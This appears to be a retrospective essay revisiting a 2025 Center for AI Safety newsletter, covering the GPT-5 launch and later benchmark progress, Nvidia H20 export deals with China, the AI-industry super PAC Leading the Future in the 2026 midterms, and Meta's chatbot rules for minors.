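Others were gloomier about the launch. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. In the *New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI did not get much better than this, and argued that the gains from training ever larger models had faded. They could point to missed forecasts such as the one in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, which predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, ten points more than GPT-5 achieved.

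Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmark scores across generations and found that GPT-5 was a major leap over GPT-4, as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. In October 2025, Hendrycks and many co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*, which scores models on ten kinds of human mental ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%.

People disagreed partly because they were comparing GPT-5 with different models. A user who had spent the summer with o3 saw a modest improvement, while someone who had last used GPT-4 in 2023 saw an enormous one. The Center described both comparisons, which makes its reading more useful than the simpler ones. But neither comparison settles whether progress was slowing, because that depends on how quickly the gains were arriving. Contrary to Marcus and Newport, METR's progress report, which covered the month of the launch, suggested that the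 length of task AI could handle alone might recently have been growing faster than the long-term trend.

The Center closed by forecasting that improvements would come continually, "not in big jumps every two years". It was right about the pace of releases. By May 2026 METR's list of models included five successors to GPT-5, from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.5. METR put the first of these, from November 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes and called it an on-trend improvement. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability. GPT-5.4 could also take in about a million tokens of text, roughly four times the figure the Center had given for GPT-5. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the list and warned the same day that METR's tasks could not reliably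 measure anything above 16 hours, about seven times GPT-5's result.

Frequent releases still sometimes brought large gains, and the Center did not say that "consolidation" meant these were over. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored 9.9% in August 2025. OpenAI reported 17.6% for GPT-5.1 that November and 52.9% for GPT-5.2 a month later. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, which Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

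The Center was more specific, writing that ChatGPT could not yet act independently enough to be broadly useful in the economy, and that agents might need better visual reasoning and a way to store lessons from their tasks in long-term memory. This was a fair description of AI in 2025. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 four points out of ten for visual processing and none for storing long-term memories.

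Visual reasoning has since improved a great deal, as the ARC-AGI-2 scores suggest, and GPT-5.4 could already operate a computer. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 is more informative because the test requires systems to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out the rules for themselves. Leading models scored under 1% when the test appeared in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The software around the model accounted for that difference of almost thirty points, which fits the Center's view that reasoning alone would not be enough. There is less evidence about memory, since ARC-AGI-3 tests what a system learns within a game, not what it retains from one week's work to the next.

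## The issue of 27 August: Nvidia's H20 chips, election money and Meta's chatbots

Of the three main stories in issue 62, the one about the H20 went back furthest, to a licence requirement in April.

### From the licence requirement to the production halt

The export limits that shaped the H20 mainly restricted a chip's processing power. The H20 does arithmetic at roughly 15% of the speed of the H100, the chip OpenAI used to train gpt-oss, but it has more memory and moves data in and out of that memory faster. Training a model depends mostly on arithmetic, while running a finished model often depends more on memory, so the H20 is much better at running models than you would expect from its processing speed.

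On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supply commitments. On 14 July the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, connected the reversal to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

Lutnick defended the sales on television the next day. The Center for AI Safety quoted him in issue 62 as saying that the United States did not sell China "our best stuff", or even its third-best, and wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

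The revenue share came nearly four weeks later. On 10 August the *Financial Times* reported that the 15% would apply to Chinese sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, in exchange for export licences. Trump confirmed it the next day and said he had asked for 20% before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, negotiated him down.

Issue 62 dates this deal to "last month", meaning July, which wrongly combines two events. The administration promised the licences first and set its price afterwards. The Center for AI Safety reported the approval on 31 July without mentioning a payment. It first mentioned the share in the 12 August issue, as something Trump had indicated he might require.

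The Center was also vague about when China turned against the chip. It wrote that a week after Lutnick's remarks, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, urged companies to suspend H20 orders. That would put the guidance in late July, before the revenue share, but the Center presented it as a reaction to a deal already in place. On 31 July the regulator publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any. Reports that officials were discouraging purchases followed in mid-August.

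Chinese regulators reportedly found Lutnick's comments "insulting", and the Center treated this as the cause of the guidance. The insult may well have mattered, but Beijing also had security worries and a domestic chip industry to protect, so it might have discouraged purchases anyway. On 22 August Reuters reported that Nvidia had asked its supplier Foxconn to suspend work on the H20.

### The legal objection

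The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has enforced this strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbour tax on exports because the charge rose with the value of the cargo and so was not a fair fee for using the harbour. A charge of 15% of revenue also rises with the value of the goods sold. A second obstacle is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which forbids the government from charging a fee for processing or considering a licence application. The Center summarised both points and called the arrangement "in effect, an export tax".

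The administration did not offer a developed legal defence that August. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. Trump presented the payment as the result of a negotiation, which suggests a possible argument that it was a contractual obligation rather than a tax. That argument is weak if a company cannot get a licence without agreeing to pay. But it was hard to challenge the payment in court, because the companies with the clearest right to sue were the ones that wanted the licences.

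### Should the United States sell the chips?

Six Democratic senators wrote to the White House on 15 August that the deal would give China access to a critical military technology. The security case against the deal is that China was short of advanced chips, so each H20 added to its computing power. American controls also restrict the machines that make these chips, and Chinese manufacturers could not produce enough of their own. Reasoning models increased the concern because they need a lot of computing after training, and the H20 is well suited to that work. The US government also has little control over who uses a chip once it is in China, and the 15% payment to the US Treasury does not reduce any of these risks.

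The case for selling is that refusing to sell would help Huawei. Most AI programmers work with Nvidia's software, and moving to another company's chips takes time and effort. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they have to make that move, and Huawei gains customers, revenue and experience that could later help it compete abroad. Huang and the White House AI adviser David Sacks both argued along these lines.

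The events of August 2025 count against this argument, though not conclusively. Nvidia's large July order from TSMC indicates that Chinese companies wanted the H20. But dependence on American chips is only useful to Washington if Beijing allows it to continue, and Beijing intervened within weeks. Lutnick had also announced the strategy in public, which gave Chinese officials a good reason to resist it. Trump called the H20 obsolete, but a chip too old to threaten American security would also do little to keep China's best developers reliant on American technology.

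### The proposal to rent chips

The Center suggested renting chips to Chinese customers through cloud services instead of selling them, and linked to a commentary from the research organisation RAND. A cloud provider keeps the hardware and can cut off a customer. Rental could still earn money for chipmakers and cloud companies, and would make it harder to pass chips on to the Chinese military. The Center gave this idea four sentences and mentioned no drawbacks.

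Renting Chinese companies access to chips in American clouds is better suited to preventing smuggling than to limiting what China can do with AI. A provider can cut off a customer's access, but the customer can keep any model it has already trained. The provider also has to know who is really using its machines and for what, which is difficult when customers work through subsidiaries or intermediaries. And Beijing could tell companies to avoid American clouds, as it told them to avoid the H20.

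Much also depends on where the chips are and who runs them. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, listed "remote access workarounds" among the ways of evading export controls. He cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The Center's proposal could work only if someone closely supervised the cloud companies, and it did not specify who would.

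### Chip sales after August 2025

On the day issue 62 came out, Nvidia reported that it had sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July. It added that American officials expected at least 15% of the revenue from licensed sales but had published no rule requiring it. Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter, but it sold only about $50 million worth. The government's 15% of that would have been at most $7.5 million, and it is not publicly known whether the government collected anything from Nvidia. AMD sold about $390 million worth of its MI308 chips to China in the last quarter of 2025. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, had said that AMD was prepared to pay the 15%, which would have come to nearly $60 million on those sales.

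China tightened its position that autumn. In September its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that the Chinese government had barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing speed, to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. The scaled-down Blackwell chip mentioned in issue 62 stayed off the market in China, though the Center had said it could ship as early as September.

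The Commerce Department set out the terms in January 2026 and said it would consider each licence application individually. Sellers had to show that American customers would still have enough chips, and shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers and rule out military use.

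The testing requirement also helped with the constitutional problem. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they would have to enter the United States before going to China. Trump imposed a 25% tariff on them when they entered, and the Constitution allows import duties. The change suggests that the administration had taken the objection to an export tax seriously, although a tariff aimed at goods meant for export could still face a challenge.

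As with the H20, an American licence for the H200 did not guarantee a sale in China. In January, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country, though Beijing reportedly approved some purchases with conditions later that month. In February, Nvidia said it had no H200 revenue from China yet and did not know whether the chips would be allowed in. In March, Huang said orders had arrived and production was restarting.

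By the end of 2026 Congress had turned its attention to chips that reached China without a licence. Issue 62 had briefly mentioned the subject, reporting that American authorities were hiding trackers in chip shipments. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, the first time he had acknowledged it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said that Nvidia had complied with export law and that the diversion happened further down the supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer".

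Senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, but that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections and Nvidia's general counsel had then stopped sales to it. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that the Justice Department was investigating. Jensen Huang also acknowledged an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, whom reports had linked to Chinese intelligence. He said he had shared no sensitive information with her and did not believe she was a spy.

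Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were about Nvidia's sales and why the government had permitted them. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Two bipartisan bills were pending. The Chip Security Act would require ways of checking where exported chips are, an idea the Center had praised in the AI Action Plan, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales.

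### Leading the Future and the midterms

The lead story in issue 62 was about Leading the Future, a super PAC formed to oppose AI regulation in the November 2026 congressional elections. Silicon Valley executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into it. The Center named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as key backers, alongside the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. It also reported that Meta was starting a super PAC in California, with tens of millions of dollars for candidates of either party who opposed AI regulation.

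The founders modelled Leading the Future on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Leading the Future's two leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, had both held senior roles at Fairshake. Fairshake had spent heavily against crypto sceptics in 2024, and many in Congress came to fear it. Its success rate was high partly because it chose easy races. In 2026 its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

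Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April 2026 that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By mid-October they had spent only $28.4 million on campaigns, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The group had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after protests from OpenAI staff. Some of the money is harder to trace. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that more than $30 million had gone through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

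The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, while rival groups spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher. This was a limited victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

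Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race supported the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate race to the Democrat Annie Andrews. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put the spending there at $4.8 million. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) put it at nearly $4.1 million.

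Groups that wanted stronger AI rules outspent the industry side, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million up to 6 November (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). The largest of these groups, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic, so part of the election was a contest between AI companies. Public First's results were mixed. It had backed Bores, and a Republican it supported in an Alabama primary lost in November, but it also opposed a Republican incumbent in Colorado who lost his seat. Two smaller groups did better. All six candidates whom Tomorrow Together opposed lost, as did all five whom Guardrails Alliance opposed.

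Those records are less impressive than they look, because Democrats won by wide margins across the country. Most Republicans backed by either camp lost. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

The Center returned to the subject on 10 November in *AISN #85* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks called the election results a success for advocates of regulation but thought it unclear how much AI had affected the races for Congress. They cited a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but noted that more people said the same of other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. The results show that $100 million was not enough to make opposing AI regulation a safe position.

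### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that permitted the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. One example of an acceptable reply described a child's body as "a work of art". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry and told Meta to preserve its records, and senators from both parties asked the company to ban romantic chatbot conversations with minors.

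The Center concluded that Meta's ambitions were "outpacing both internal controls and external oversight". The part about internal controls may understate Meta's responsibility, since its own staff had reviewed and approved the rules.

At the end of August Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to minors, using a consumer-protection approach that Hashim and Irwin trace to New Mexico's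 case against Meta.
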